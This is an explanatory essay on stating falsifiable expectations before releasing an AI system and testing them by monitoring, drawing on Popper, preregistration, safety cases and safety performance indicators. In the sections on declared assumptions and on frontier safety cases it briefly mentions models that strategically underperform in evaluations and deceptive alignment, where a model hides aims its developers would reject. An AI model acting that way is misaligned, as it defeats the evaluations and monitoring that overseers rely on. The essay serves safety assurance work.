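# Stating falsifiable expectations before an AI deployment and checking them by monitoring

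## What it means to state an expectation before an AI deployment

AI developers test their systems before release, but how a system behaves afterwards depends on people and circumstances that no test reproduces in full. Developers can therefore write down, before release, what they expect the system to do in use and which observations would show that prediction to be wrong, and then monitor for those observations. The method comes from the philosophy of science and from the experimental practice of recording predictions before collecting data.

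Suppose that two companies each release an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The first monitors its assistant for a month and reports that the release went as expected. The second wrote down before the release that it expected at most 20 seriously wrong answers per 100,000 in weeks two and three, and that 29 or more in a sample of 100,000 would mean it was wrong. The gap between 20 and 29 allows for chance variation in the sample. Both companies then find 34 seriously wrong answers in such a sample. The second company has to concede that it misjudged its own system, while the first can stand by its report because nobody else knows what it expected, and it may not have known either.

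An *expectation* is a statement of what a deployment will lead to, over a named population and period, that someone records before seeing the relevant data. In the note, the population is the set of answers that the assistant gives to its users. The *measurement window* is the period after release whose data count for or against the expectation, which in the note is weeks two and three. A *refuting observation* is a result, named in advance, that would show the expectation to be false, in this case a count of 29 or more. *Monitoring* means measuring a deployed system and its effects by a procedure fixed beforehand. Here, the procedure has to cover how the company draws its sample and who decides that an answer is seriously wrong. Storing logs in case somebody wants them later is not monitoring in this sense. *Preregistration* means depositing the predictions and rules of analysis in a dated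 record before seeing the outcomes.

Much of the interest in such notes comes from their use alongside a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument is about what will happen after release, while most of the evidence available when someone writes it comes from before. An expectation picks out something that ought to be observable in the world if the argument is sound. (Safety engineers already have an instrument for making the link, the safety performance indicator: a metric with a threshold, tied to one particular claim in the safety case.)

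### Targets, alarms and test scores

"Expectation" can also mean a demand, as when a manager expects punctuality. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) uses the word that way. People's expectations supply "prescriptions", such as a particular hospital's protocols, and the monitoring system flags any output that departs from them. A prescription is a target, which records what we want rather than what we predict. The medicines company may want no seriously wrong answers and still believe that there will be about 20. A system that misses its target falls short of what its makers wanted, whereas a missed expectation shows that they didn't understand the system well enough to predict it. Their other beliefs about its safety probably rest on the same understanding. This applies even when the result is better than expected. A team that predicted between 10 and 20 wrong answers and finds none has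 met its target, but it still needs to explain why its prediction was wrong. Its method for spotting wrong answers may be broken.

An alarm threshold sets the point at which somebody acts. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) has teams define alert thresholds when they set a system's objectives, and the interview questions in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) include one for an organisation's leaders: "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" The answer depends on the consequences of acting or not acting, so a sensible team can set its threshold far from the number of errors it expects. During launch week it might switch the assistant off after five wrong answers, because a false alarm then does little harm. It might tolerate 200 if patients had nowhere else to ask. With the threshold at 200, a fortnight without an alarm could mean 20 wrong answers or 150,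 so the lack of an alarm is poor evidence that the team's expectation was right.

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines procurement rules such as Canada's directive on automated decisions, which requires government departments to monitor the outcomes of their systems, in part to guard against unintended ones. The paper notes that checking a metric against a threshold is relatively easy once someone has chosen the metric. It warns, however, that every technique for flagging anomalies needs someone to specify what an anomaly would look like, and so can miss consequences that nobody foresaw. Written expectations have the same weakness. The company's note covers only wrong answers, so checking it would not reveal, for example, that patients had stopped seeing their doctor.

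A pre-release test score measures how a system performed in the laboratory. Using it to form an expectation about deployment also requires a belief about the conditions of use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average success rate of 62.5 per cent. In one of them success depends on how winding the road is, in another on how thick the fog is, and in two of them it follows no simple pattern. In a flat, misty region, the fog-sensitive and bend-sensitive cars would have different success rates despite their identical averages. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks often give only a narrow view of how a system behaves in changing surroundings. A developer who publishes "99.98 per cent correct on our test set" has therefore not yet predicted how the system will perform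 after release.

### Why the expectation has to come first

People are bad at remembering what they expected. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to put probabilities on possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. There were fifteen outcomes for each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trips, the same students were asked, without warning, to recall the probabilities they had given. For events they now believed had happened, about three-quarters generally recalled higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, which should worry anyone who reviews a release half a year later. On a line fitted to the typical answers, an outcome first rated at 10 per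 cent, and later believed to have happened, was remembered as about 58 per cent. The opposite error was weaker. Only 57 per cent of the students lowered their remembered figures for events that had not happened, a result that chance could explain.

Hindsight bias has been replicated. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged the actual outcome about 61 per cent likely under hindsight instructions and about 50 per cent likely under foresight instructions. Discussing the Nixon study, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events. The remark points to a motive for hiding surprise as well as to the bias itself, and a note written beforehand helps with both.

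A team that defines success after seeing the results has too many ways to succeed, even if its memory is perfect. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five aspects of health, and then identifies the one that improved as the one that mattered. A deployed AI system yields many more than five numbers. If a team tracks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

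Analysts can correct for the number of tests if they have kept count, but they can't count the choices they would have made differently if the data had looked different. Nosek and colleagues take this problem from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who named it the garden of forking paths. When analysts inspected the 34 wrong answers, they found that six came from users trying to trick the assistant and three concerned a medicine whose maker withdrew it in the middle of week two. Excluding those nine is defensible and brings the count to 25, which is under 29, but nobody would have looked for answers to exclude if the first count had been 22.

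The people doing the counting usually have a stake in the result. Nosek and colleagues say this of scientists, whose careers benefit from positive, clean findings, and add that good intentions don't protect against bias because motivated reasoning can be unconscious. In AI, the pressure comes from the release schedule. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* lists the incentive to deploy rapidly among the factors that worsen the weaknesses of pre-release evaluation. A dated note doesn't remove the motive, but it does mean that anyone who wants to move the threshold from 29 to 40 has to change a document that other people have read.

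When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, somebody should still find out why. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* places more importance on whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, because only anticipation helps a developer decide where to deploy the next robot.

### Popper and preregistration

The logic behind the method is Karl Popper's. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that a theory that can explain any case has a defect, however impressive it looks to its admirers. He contrasted such theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight passing close to the sun would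 bend by an amount that astronomers could calculate and, during an eclipse, measure. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had definitely found no shift, as everybody before Einstein would have expected, the result would have refuted the theory.

Popper concluded that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. "At most 20" rules out more than "at most 200" does. He also held that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. Suppose the company's previous assistant gave 18 seriously wrong answers per 100,000, and anyone would have guessed that the new one would do about the same. A result of 19 would then be little evidence that the company understood the new system. Forecasters call a simple rival prediction such as "no change from the last model" a *baseline*, and an expectation has to predict better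 than the baseline to be informative.

Popper described two ways to protect a theory from being proved wrong. The first is to make its predictions vague, as astrologers do, so that they can hardly fail. A release plan that predicts "generally reliable performance with isolated issues" is hard to prove wrong for the same reason. The second is to add an assumption after the theory fails a test, so that the failure no longer counts against it. Popper thought that this was always possible and that it always lowered the theory's scientific standing.

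Sometimes, though, the added assumption is true. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that a single study cannot settle whether a prediction failed because of the core idea or an auxiliary assumption. Physics World's *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* makes the related objection that a claimed falsification may itself be a mistake. For example, 12 of the 34 wrong answers might be correct ones that a careless grader marked wrong. So the refuting observation shows only that the expectation or at least one of the assumptions behind the measurement is false. The practical remedy is to write down those assumptions too and to test the grader before release, when nobody yet knows whether its errors will favor the expectation or count against it.

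Popper recommended the same habit in politics. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, he describes a reformer who makes small adjustments, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", and avoids any reform too complex for him to disentangle causes from effects. A reform resembles an AI release more than an eclipse does, because the reformer intervenes in what he observes. *Fine Tuning Policy* is sceptical of this approach, and argues that American health care reached its present state through such small adjustments, with each new policy creating the problem that the next one addressed. Small corrections work where feedback is quick and accurate, the rules stay the same, and the person who receives the feedback has a reason to act on it. It is fair to hold AI developers to the same conditions. A company that gives every user a new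 model, a new interface and a new price on the same day breaks Popper's rule about complexity, because it will struggle to tell which change caused which effect.

Experimental scientists turned the principle into a routine called preregistration. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a discoverable repository before they observe the outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. Without such a plan, readers can't easily detect outcome switching, which *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* defines as replacing the originally planned outcomes with statistically more appealing ones. Precision matters for the reason Popper gave. A predicted range for the size of an effect is a more severe test than a predicted direction, according to *Improving statistical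 reporting in psychology*.

The reasons for preregistration are clearer than the evidence that it works. Nosek and colleagues, who advocate it, report that positive results dropped sharply in one sample of clinical trials once researchers had to register their main outcomes, but they concede that the support is correlational and that experimental evidence is still insufficient. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a check of 16 preregistered psychology papers that found frequent departures from the plan, and it argues that sticking rigidly to a faulty plan can also produce invalid statistics. Nosek and colleagues answer the first objection with the example of a researcher who planned to test 100 infants, could recruit only 60, and had not foreseen that some would fall asleep. She can report the changes and her reasons, and readers can judge them, which they could not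 do if there had been no plan. That seems right for deployments too, where a team may not foresee a logging failure in week two. But it depends on someone outside the company being able to see both the note stating the expectation and the departures from it.

Most AI developers are some way from stating falsifiable expectations before deployment, even in medicine, where preregistered trials are familiar. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Such a plan does not have to include a prediction.

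How useful the method is for AI depends on whether a developer can turn "this system is safe enough" into a statement that monitoring could refute, and has the resources to make the observations needed to check it. It also depends on what happens to that statement when users react to the system. In one example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, people who use an assistant for months adapt their requests to its past successes and failures. The medicines company based its figure of 20 on the questions people were asking before the release, but by week three, users who have come to trust the assistant may be asking harder ones. Users may also react to a published forecast, whereas starlight bends by the same amount whatever astronomers predict. Popper called the influence of predictions on events the "Oedipus effect".

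## Turning a safety claim into an expectation that can be refuted

Safety cannot be counted, so testing a safety claim by monitoring requires replacing the claim with something countable. Suppose a government agency plans to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about welfare benefits, such as who can claim and by when. The chatbot's developers believe that "the assistant is safe for claimants". Turning this belief into an expectation takes seven decisions, most of which narrow the meaning of "safe" to something the agency can check.

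### From "safe for claimants" to a number

The developers first choose which claim to test. The assistant could harm people by giving wrong advice, leaking their personal details, or responding badly to someone in a crisis. No single measurement covers all of these harms, so each needs its own expectation. The developers choose wrong advice, and write that the assistant very rarely gives answers that would cause a claimant to lose money or miss a deadline.

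Then they fix the population and the setting. They count answers to members of the public who use the agency's website in English, with the model that is live on release day, and leave out questions from staff who are testing the assistant. They also have to pick a unit, because the agency's press office and its critics would quote different figures for the same system. If 20 answers in every 100,000 (one in 5,000) are seriously wrong, a claimant who asks ten unrelated questions has about a one in 500 chance of getting at least one such answer, and an assistant that gives a million answers a month gives about 200 of them.

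The quantity is the number of seriously wrong answers per 100,000, so the developers need to define "seriously wrong". They decide that an answer is seriously wrong if following it would lead a claimant to lose £50 or more, or to miss the deadline for a claim or an appeal. This includes telling someone that she has three months to appeal when she has one, but not getting an office's closing time wrong by an hour.

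The measuring procedure specifies how to count errors in the assistant's logs. The agency will draw 100,000 answers at random. Reading them all at two minutes each would take over 3,300 hours, so a second language model will screen them and pass the doubtful ones to experienced benefits advisers, whose decision is final. This saves a great deal of work, but the screening model may miss errors that an adviser would have caught.

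The developers now commit to a number, at most 20 per 100,000. If they had known too little to choose a number, they could have predicted a direction instead, such as fewer serious errors than the agency's telephone advisers make.

The measurement window covers weeks two through five after release, because journalists and curious civil servants may account for much of the traffic in week one. The window also limits what the result can show. If benefit rates change every April and the window closes in March, a low count is no evidence that the assistant will apply the new rates correctly, and the agency needs a second expectation for April.

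Last comes the refuting observation, which is 29 or more confirmed errors in the sample. How far that figure has to stand above 20 depends on how many answers the agency samples. The developers also write down what would void the test, such as a fault that loses more than a tenth of the logs. Otherwise a team that dislikes its result will be tempted to discover that the logs were unreliable. The finished expectation reads:

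> In weeks two to five after release, at most 20 in every 100,000 answers that the assistant gives to the public in English will be seriously wrong. We will draw 100,000 answers at random, screen them with a second model and count those confirmed by benefits advisers as seriously wrong. A count of 29 or more will show that we were wrong.

This is much weaker than "safe for claimants". In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, which Bishop (2014) quotes in *Safety Cases*, Martyn Thomas proposed four questions for dealing with the difference. What properties does the system need? What evidence would show that it has them? If that evidence is impractical to get, what is the strongest related property for which it would be practical? And what will we do about the gap? Thomas wrote that the usual answer to the last question is to rely on having followed best practice. He thought professional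 integrity required showing the customer or regulator the whole chain of reasoning and asking them to acknowledge that it was good enough. The agency therefore needs a safety case that argues from a low count of seriously wrong answers to the safety of claimants.

### Where an expectation attaches to a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its setting and the assumptions under which the case holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those claims. The paper sketches a safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). The objective in that sketch is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths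 is below one in ten million.

Monitoring cannot test that objective, because a model a thousand times more dangerous than the objective allows would still go 10,000 years, on average, between such events. The expectation has to be about something that happens often enough to count or can be measured directly. One candidate is the sketch's assumption about capability gains. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools), and it requires a new safety case once the gains exceed that allowance. A developer could turn this into an expectation by naming a test, the score that corresponds to the full allowance, and a window of twelve months.

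For the benefits chatbot, the evidence might be a pre-release test on questions from old telephone calls. The argument would be that good results on this test suggest a low error rate in use, and that a low error rate would keep claimants safe. Expectations could be attached to this argument as follows.

| Part of the safety case | Statement | Expectation for weeks two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is safe for claimants | None directly |
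| Claim | Seriously wrong answers are very rare | At most 20 per 100,000 |
| Claim | People in urgent need reach a human adviser | At least 95 per cent of them do |
| Assumption | Claimants ask about the benefits that the pre-release test covered | At most 10 per cent of questions concern other benefits |
| Assumption | The screening model catches serious errors | It flags at least 190 of 200 errors that advisers plant in the sample |

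A claim can prove correct even when the assumptions behind it are wrong. Suppose the advisers confirm only 12 serious errors, but 35 per cent of the questions concern benefits that were missing from the test. The claim was correct, but the agency believed it for a reason that turned out to be wrong, so it has less cause for confidence about the following month than the figure of 12 suggests.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify such assumptions, and that outside experts should review the justifications. They focus on evaluations, which are tests developers use to argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities. For an existing model, they identify three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones,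 and that the evaluators got the model to perform at its best. They list seven more for forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. They believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and that development should stop where the justification is inadequate.

A developer can often test the assumptions it has declared. If it assumes that its evaluators saw the model's best performance, it could publish some of the tasks the model failed and state that it expects nobody to get the released model to complete any of them within six months. A single working demonstration would refute this expectation. Other assumptions are hard to test this way. Barnett and Thiergart mention models that strategically underperform in evaluations, and such a model might also hide its abilities from users. An assumption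 without a testable expectation may still be true, but readers of the safety case should know that observations after release are unlikely to correct it if it is false.

### Defeaters

Safety engineers use the term *defeater* for a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make the search for defeaters part of writing the safety case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim, such as a batch of answers with the wrong appeal deadline. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim, which may still be true. For example, if agency staff wrote all the test questions and they phrase things more precisely than claimants do, a good test result is a poor guide to performance in use. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses the separate term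 "undermining" for doubts about whether the evidence is reliable, as when a grader has been careless.

Assurance 2.0 exposes defeaters by requiring each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the lower claims guarantee the higher one. If they don't, the writers have to add a side claim that makes the step deductive, and find evidence for it. In the agency's case, "seriously wrong answers are very rare" and "people in urgent need reach a human adviser" don't guarantee that the assistant is safe for claimants. The missing side claim is that the assistant cannot harm them in any other way. Once this claim is written down, readers can see that the agency hasn't supported it.

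Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence can discriminate between a claim and its opposite. They discuss a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, in which *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that fits both possibilities equally well, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the agency cites the small number of complaints in its first month as evidence. Most claimants never find out that an answer was wrong, so the probability of few complaints might be 95 per cent if the true error rate is 20 per 100,000 and 85 per cent if it is 40. The measure is then about 0.06. A count below 29 in a sample of 100,000 has a probability of about 97 per cent at the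 lower rate and 3 per cent at the higher one, which gives a measure of 0.94. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating these numbers in most cases. They think considering the question informally, in terms of low, medium and high, already brings significant benefits.

Assurance 2.0 allows a safety case to keep some doubts, provided that its writers have examined them and consciously decided to accept them. But small doubts add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the framework to a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of a frontier model for cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the fragment's seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly where a component requires a judgement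 about the future, though several different arguments for the same claim might help. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which restates the framework, denies that a single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

Monitoring can check judgements about the future, so a doubt that the developers have knowingly left in the safety case is one of the best things to state an expectation about. For example, the agency could turn "we cannot rule out that claimants phrase their questions differently from our staff" into an expectation with little change.

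### Safety performance indicators

The autonomous-vehicle industry has a standard way of tying monitoring to claims, the safety performance indicator (SPI), which is required by UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. UL 4600 originally described SPIs broadly as performance metrics related to safety, and people tended to apply the label to metrics that had little to do with safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed a narrower definition that ties a metric and its threshold to one particular claim. The metric's values must be measured rather than derived from theory, and if they cross the threshold, the claim is false.

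Under this definition, how smoothly a car takes corners is an SPI only if the safety case relies on it, even though it matters to passengers. One camera's 1 per cent miss rate isn't an SPI either, because whether that rate is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect. Koopman and Kane explain an SPI's purpose through its violation, which shows engineers that they missed something when they thought they had covered everything. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, quote the narrower definition as the standard's own.

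An SPI's threshold, like an alarm's, may be far from what anybody predicts. Suppose the agency's telephone advisers make 100 serious errors per 100,000 answers, and the safety case argues only that the chatbot is no worse. The SPI's threshold is then 100, even if the developers expect at most 20. If monitoring finds 60, the safety claim stands but the developers' expectation was wrong, and a team that tracked only the SPI would not find that out.

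Even a clear threshold needs interpretation. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, the engineers have to look at the history of the whole fleet to tell whether it was the one they had allowed for or part of a trend.

SPIs are either lagging or leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as a sensor failing to detect pedestrians or a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) quotes the Baker panel's similar criticism that the oil company BP relied on after-the-fact indicators, which made it harder for BP to notice that process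 safety was deteriorating. The panel also warned companies not to treat indicators of personal safety as measures of process safety. The agency could make a similar mistake if it tracked how polite its assistant is and treated that as a measure of safety.

Leading indicators provide more data, since near misses outnumber collisions, but using them also assumes that the events counted precede harm. For example, the benefits chatbot might draw on an out-of-date guidance page in 2 per cent of its answers. That rate is a leading indicator of serious errors only if old pages produce wrong answers, and they won't if the rules on them haven't changed. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing predictions based on leading metrics with later results from lagging metrics, and recalibrating the leading ones. Developers who do this are in effect stating an expectation about their own indicators.

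In *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023) derived indicators from a real safety case. It covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, by ejecting the beam before it can damage the machine. The safety case had about 500 nodes and recorded doubts alongside claims. The 19 indicators, 12 lagging and 7 leading, came mainly from important claims and unresolved doubts. One claim was that the system would identify detector failures and report them to the control room. Its indicator was less than one unreported critical failure per run. Another indicator was at most one badly timed ejection of the beam in 365 days.

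CERN's experts found the indicators reasonable and said that the machine's existing post-mortem system largely covered them. So the exercise mostly identified things that good engineers were already watching, although the discussions also helped to identify some possible losses that had not yet occurred. The indicator for unreported failures is the most instructive for AI developers. Counting these failures requires a way to find them that doesn't depend on reports. At CERN, sensors record what happens throughout the machine. The benefits agency has its random sample, without which it would learn only about the errors that claimants noticed.

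Ratiu and colleagues set out the general argument for relying on SPIs, which they think engineers usually leave implicit. Their top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it: that the engineers have defined enough of the right SPIs, that they collect and analyse violations in time, and that they respond adequately, which can mean anything from lowering a vehicle's speed to grounding the fleet. They then raise eleven challenges to their own argument. The most basic is that no set of SPIs can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. They also point out that a violated SPI means its claim is false, but the claim can be false even when the SPI is not violated.

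They propose to watch for this with eight "meta-SPIs", which check whether the monitoring itself is working. One detects losses that occur when no SPI on a lower-level claim has registered a violation. Another detects new violations that arrive before the engineers have finished analysing earlier ones of the same kind, a sign that the safety team is overwhelmed. At the benefits agency, the first would register a violation if a tribunal reported that 40 claimants had missed their appeal deadlines because they followed the assistant's advice, in a month when the sample contained only 15 serious errors of any kind and the other indicators looked normal. The paper is presented as initial work and leaves validating the meta-SPIs for the future, so it offers a well-organised list of ways SPIs can fail but no evidence yet of how often they do.

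### Dynamic safety cases for frontier models

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that engineers keep revising throughout a system's life. Ratiu and colleagues credit the term to Denney, Pai and Habli in 2015. In December 2024, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, by Cârlan and others, extended the idea from vehicles to frontier models. Frontier models need this revision at least as much as vehicles do, since users can find new abilities in a model after its release. But the idea is harder to apply to them, because there was little to revise. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* observed that frontier companies had yet to publish a first safety case, and proposed a feedback mechanism between safety cases and developers' general safety policies.

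Later work has accepted the principle but mostly left out the numbers. Barrett and colleagues asked how confident one can be in a safety case, but left updating that confidence from SPI monitoring to future research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The assessors commend the provision and ask for more detail on what would make an update necessary. The request is fair because, under the quoted wording, a developer could see almost any result and truthfully say that it had not deemed an update necessary.

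Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a release on the grounds that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step among many. They want safety cases that run from the design stage until the system is retired.

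Their own example covers two hazards, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it is hiding aims that its developers would reject. For each hazard, the argument has separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The later branches include the claim that monitoring detects dangerous output, and the evidence for it is an "X%" success rate. A placeholder is reasonable in a template, but no observation can refute X. Even with a number filled in, the rate would measure how well the monitoring works, as the agency's figure of 190 planted errors out of 200 does. The argument would still need a prediction of how often the model produces dangerous output.

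### Expectations that nothing would break

Even an expectation with a number, a time window and a claim it supports tests nothing if the measuring procedure could not have produced a bad result. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, named this problem probative blindness, which they define as safety activities providing assurance even where that assurance is unwarranted.

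The benefits agency could make this mistake by accident. Suppose its assistant has a filter that blocks any draft answer it judges to be seriously wrong, and the agency reuses that filter as its screening model to save money. Every answer in the sample has already passed the filter, so the filter will pass nearly all of them again. The advisers will receive almost nothing to check, and the error count will be close to zero however bad the assistant is. The agency could expose the fault by planting 200 known errors in the sample, as long as it chose errors that the filter had previously missed.

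Definitions can have the same effect. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, lists circular definition, which means defining a key term so that the claim is trivially true. The agency would do this if it called an answer seriously wrong only when the answer contradicted the guidance page it was based on. An answer that faithfully repeated an outdated page would then never count as seriously wrong.

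In the 2014 discussion, Rae asked fellow safety engineers how often they had seen an analysis of a finished or nearly finished design show that the design was not safe enough and lead to a correction. He had seen this happen only when somebody reviewed an analysis, never when somebody carried one out. AI developers can ask the same about their monitoring. If three years of monthly reports have never contained an unwelcome surprise, the systems may be very good, or the reports may be unable to reveal problems.

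An expectation can also be so loose that even a bad system would meet it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the claim that a system "passed N tests", which almost any system will eventually do if its failures are ignored. They replace this claim with one of N failure-free demands in succession and no other failures, which would be hard for an unreliable system to meet.

Developers can check whether an expectation is loose by imagining a system they would be ashamed to have released and asking whether it would pass. The agency's developers might imagine an assistant that makes 100 serious errors per 100,000, five times their prediction. This assistant would almost always pass if it took 200 errors in the sample to refute the expectation, but almost never if it took 29.

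An expectation that sounds strict can be the easiest to meet. "No claimant will lose their home because of the assistant's advice in weeks two to five" allows no failures, but evictions take months, so even a dreadful assistant would meet it. A loose expectation can usually be fixed by lowering the number or choosing a more frequent event. An expectation whose measurement would miss the failure needs a different way of measuring, which takes more work, so it is probably more likely to go uncorrected.

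### Whether deliberate refutation cures confirmation bias

Critics object that safety cases encourage people to look for supporting evidence, since the team writing one generally wants to release the system and sets out to show that it is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge the criticism that such cases create a false sense of assurance. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Expectations have the same problem, because developers who want to release a system will be drawn to ones that monitoring is unlikely to refute.

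Defenders of the method reply that the same structure can help people who want to prove the developer wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to act as "safety-case red-teamers" because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Bishop argued in 2014 that a failed attempt to falsify a claim can raise confidence in it. He added that Britain's nuclear regulators take this approach and require confidence-building measures that are independent of the supplier and could in principle refute the claim.

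The reply is sound only if the people attempting the refutation are good at it, and Greenwell and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they are. Two of them independently looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. In a case about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only 4 were the same. Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated error after the first few instances. The rest is harder to explain. For example, each reviewer found two passages with misleading or ambiguous language, but they were different passages.

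In the safety case for European airspace as a whole, the two reviewers found 10 and 8 fallacies, with 4 in common. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and their method gives an estimate of 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 fallacies here, of which the reviewers together found 14. This assumes that all the fallacies were equally easy to spot. If some were harder, the true number was probably higher. When reviewers try to refute a claim and fail, this should therefore raise confidence less than it seems to, unless we know what share of real faults they would have caught. The study covered only three documents and two reviewers and was not designed to measure agreement, so its figures are only a rough guide.

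Monitoring can catch faults that even a very good reviewer wouldn't think of. For example, a reviewer might not foresee that claimants will ask the benefits assistant about a grant that the government abolished last year. Some will ask, and if the assistant tells them to apply, the wrong answers can turn up in the random sample. But the developers still decide what counts as a serious error and how many such errors would refute their expectation, and their bias can affect both decisions. The deliberate search for refutation is probably most useful when they make those decisions, before the release. The agency could show its draft expectation to welfare-rights advisers who think the assistant will fail, and ask them what they would count as proof.

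## How much monitoring it takes to refute or support an expectation

The benefits agency predicted at most 20 seriously wrong answers per 100,000, and said that finding 29 in a sample of 100,000 would prove the prediction wrong. A much smaller sample would have provided almost no evidence either way. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the agency would find no serious errors 82 per cent of the time if the assistant's error rate were exactly the predicted maximum, and 67 per cent of the time if the rate were twice that.

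### The refutation threshold

When many answers each have a small chance of being wrong, the number of errors in a random sample very nearly follows a Poisson distribution. If samples of a given size contain λ errors on average, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For λ = 20, this gives 8.9 per cent for exactly 20 errors, 1.3 per cent for 29 and 0.8 per cent for 30. The probability of 29 or more errors is 3.4 per cent, and the probability of 28 or more is slightly over 5 per cent. So if the agency accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of conceding when its prediction was right, 29 is the lowest threshold it can use.

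It also needs to know how often the test would catch a bad assistant. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000, the same sum with λ = 40 gives a 97 per cent chance of catching it. This probability is the *power* of the test, and it depends heavily on sample size.

| True errors per 100,000 | 10,000 answers, refuted at 6 | 100,000 answers, refuted at 29 | 1,000,000 answers, refuted at 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
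| 20 (as predicted) | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 25 | 4% | 24% | 95% |
| 30 | 8% | 60% | over 99% |
| 40 | 21% | 97% | over 99% |

With 100,000 answers, the agency's test is good at detecting a doubled error rate but mediocre at detecting a rate of 30. With 10,000, it would miss a doubled rate nearly four times in five, and it would reach a 95 per cent chance of detection only if the true rate were about 105. A team that can check only 10,000 answers can still state its expectation, but it should also publish the test's power, or readers will take a pass as stronger evidence than it is.

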